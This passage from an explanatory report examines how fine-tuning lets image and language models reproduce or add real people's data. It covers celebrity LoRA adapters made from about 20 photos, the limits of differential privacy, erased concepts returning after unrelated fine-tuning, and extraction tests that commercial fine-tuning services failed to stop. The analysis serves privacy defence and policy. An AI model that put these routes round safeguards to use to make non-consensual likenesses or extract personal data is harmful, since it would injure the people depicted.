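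Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text that the user did not ask for. About 40% of the passages longer than 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced came from a different part of the book than the summary described. Those passages often resembled the requested one in meaning. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support messages might therefore receive somebody else's words without trying to extract them.

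### Twenty photographs and an adapter

Some people fine-tune image models to add a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted such models on Civitai, a website where people share image models. By the end of 2024 it hosted 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", almost all of them made to produce realistic pictures of a real person. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 80% were LoRA adapters.

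Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer image model, on Civitai and another large repository, Hugging Face. They judged about 2,080 to be models of identifiable people, 96% of them women. None of these models came with a statement that the person had consented. Names and tags suggested that many were meant for sexual images, although the researchers did not generate any pictures to check.

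Most subjects of the popular models were actors and musicians. But the "Celebrity" tag also covered people few would call celebrities, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Such a person probably had few or no captioned photographs in Stable Diffusion's training data.

Many of the models' makers reported using as few as 20 photographs, and a consumer computer is enough. Verma and colleagues estimated hundreds for pretraining. This difference makes sense because pretraining scatters one person's photographs among hundreds of millions of other pictures, while an adapter's training data is almost entirely pictures of that person, and the software goes over them many times. The base model can already draw faces, so the adapter only has to learn how this face differs from others.

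A cap on the original data cannot prevent someone from fine-tuning the released model on new photographs of a person, because those photographs are never subject to the cap. Even a cap of zero would leave a model that can draw faces. DP doesn't prevent it either. In the post-processing proof, let F be fine-tuning on 20 photographs of Ana, and let T be the set of models that draw her recognizably. F might produce a model in T 95% of the time whether or not the original data included her. The DP guarantee would then hold perfectly, even though strangers could generate pictures of her.

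Giving a model text about a person doesn't even require fine-tuning. Someone who wants a model to discuss Ana's home address can put the address in the prompt.

### Whether leaving someone out makes them harder to add

Leaving an entire field of knowledge out of pretraining can make it hard to put back later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The models resisted relearning through as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. Safeguards added after pretraining had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompts.

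One person is a far smaller subject. If each of Ana's 400 records had 1,000 tokens, her data would total 400,000 tokens, less than a seven-hundredth of what those models withstood. Learning about her also requires no new skills, because a model that has already learned how biographies and addresses work needs only the details. To slow down someone who wanted to add a face, filtering would have to remove faces in general, which would ruin the model for most ordinary uses.

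Leaving material out of the training data is more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Instead of retraining an image model, a developer may try to erase a concept from the finished weights, so that a name or an artist's style in a prompt no longer has its usual effect. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Vinith Suriyakumar, Rohan Alur and colleagues found that erased concepts could come back without any attack, when they fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion on seemingly unrelated images.

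The addresses that Li and colleagues unlearned did not come back, so the outcome depends on the method and perhaps on the kind of model. Their matched model is the safer precedent because it had never trained on the targets, and the adapters recovered nothing from it. To be sure that later users will not revive Ana's details by chance, a developer should leave the records out before pretraining instead of suppressing them afterwards.

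### Controls on access and distribution

A developer who keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the data that customers upload and filter what the resulting models produce. Chen and colleagues tried their test on two commercial services in 2023, found that neither protected against it, and reported the problem to the companies. Filters can help but are not reliable. Google's filters blocked some of Gemini's output from *Sapiens* and other books, but the runs of at least 50 words that Gemini still produced covered 42% of *Sapiens*. To block Ana's details in the same way, a company would also have to keep a list of them.

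Once the weights are public, control passes to the sites that host adapters. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face prohibited content that showed people without their explicit consent. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people on its pages but did not clearly ban models that could produce them. Hawkins and colleagues found that real people were the subject of 3.8% of the models they examined on Hugging Face and 18.5% of those on Civitai. Hugging Face's stricter rule may have contributed to that gap, but the sites also attract different users, and the Civitai sample included only adapters.

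Enforcement appears to matter as much as the wording of a site's rules. Civitai prohibited realistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models made to produce them. Hugging Face had a broader rule but still hosted almost 200 models of real people, and it seemed to act mostly on complaints. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require proof of consent before accepting a model of a real person, and ban repeat offenders. Bans could have a large effect, since one user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, but about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

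Such rules make it harder for a stranger to find a ready-made model of Ana. They can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and they don't stop someone from making an adapter at home and never sharing it. In those cases, she would have to rely on laws against making or spreading the pictures.
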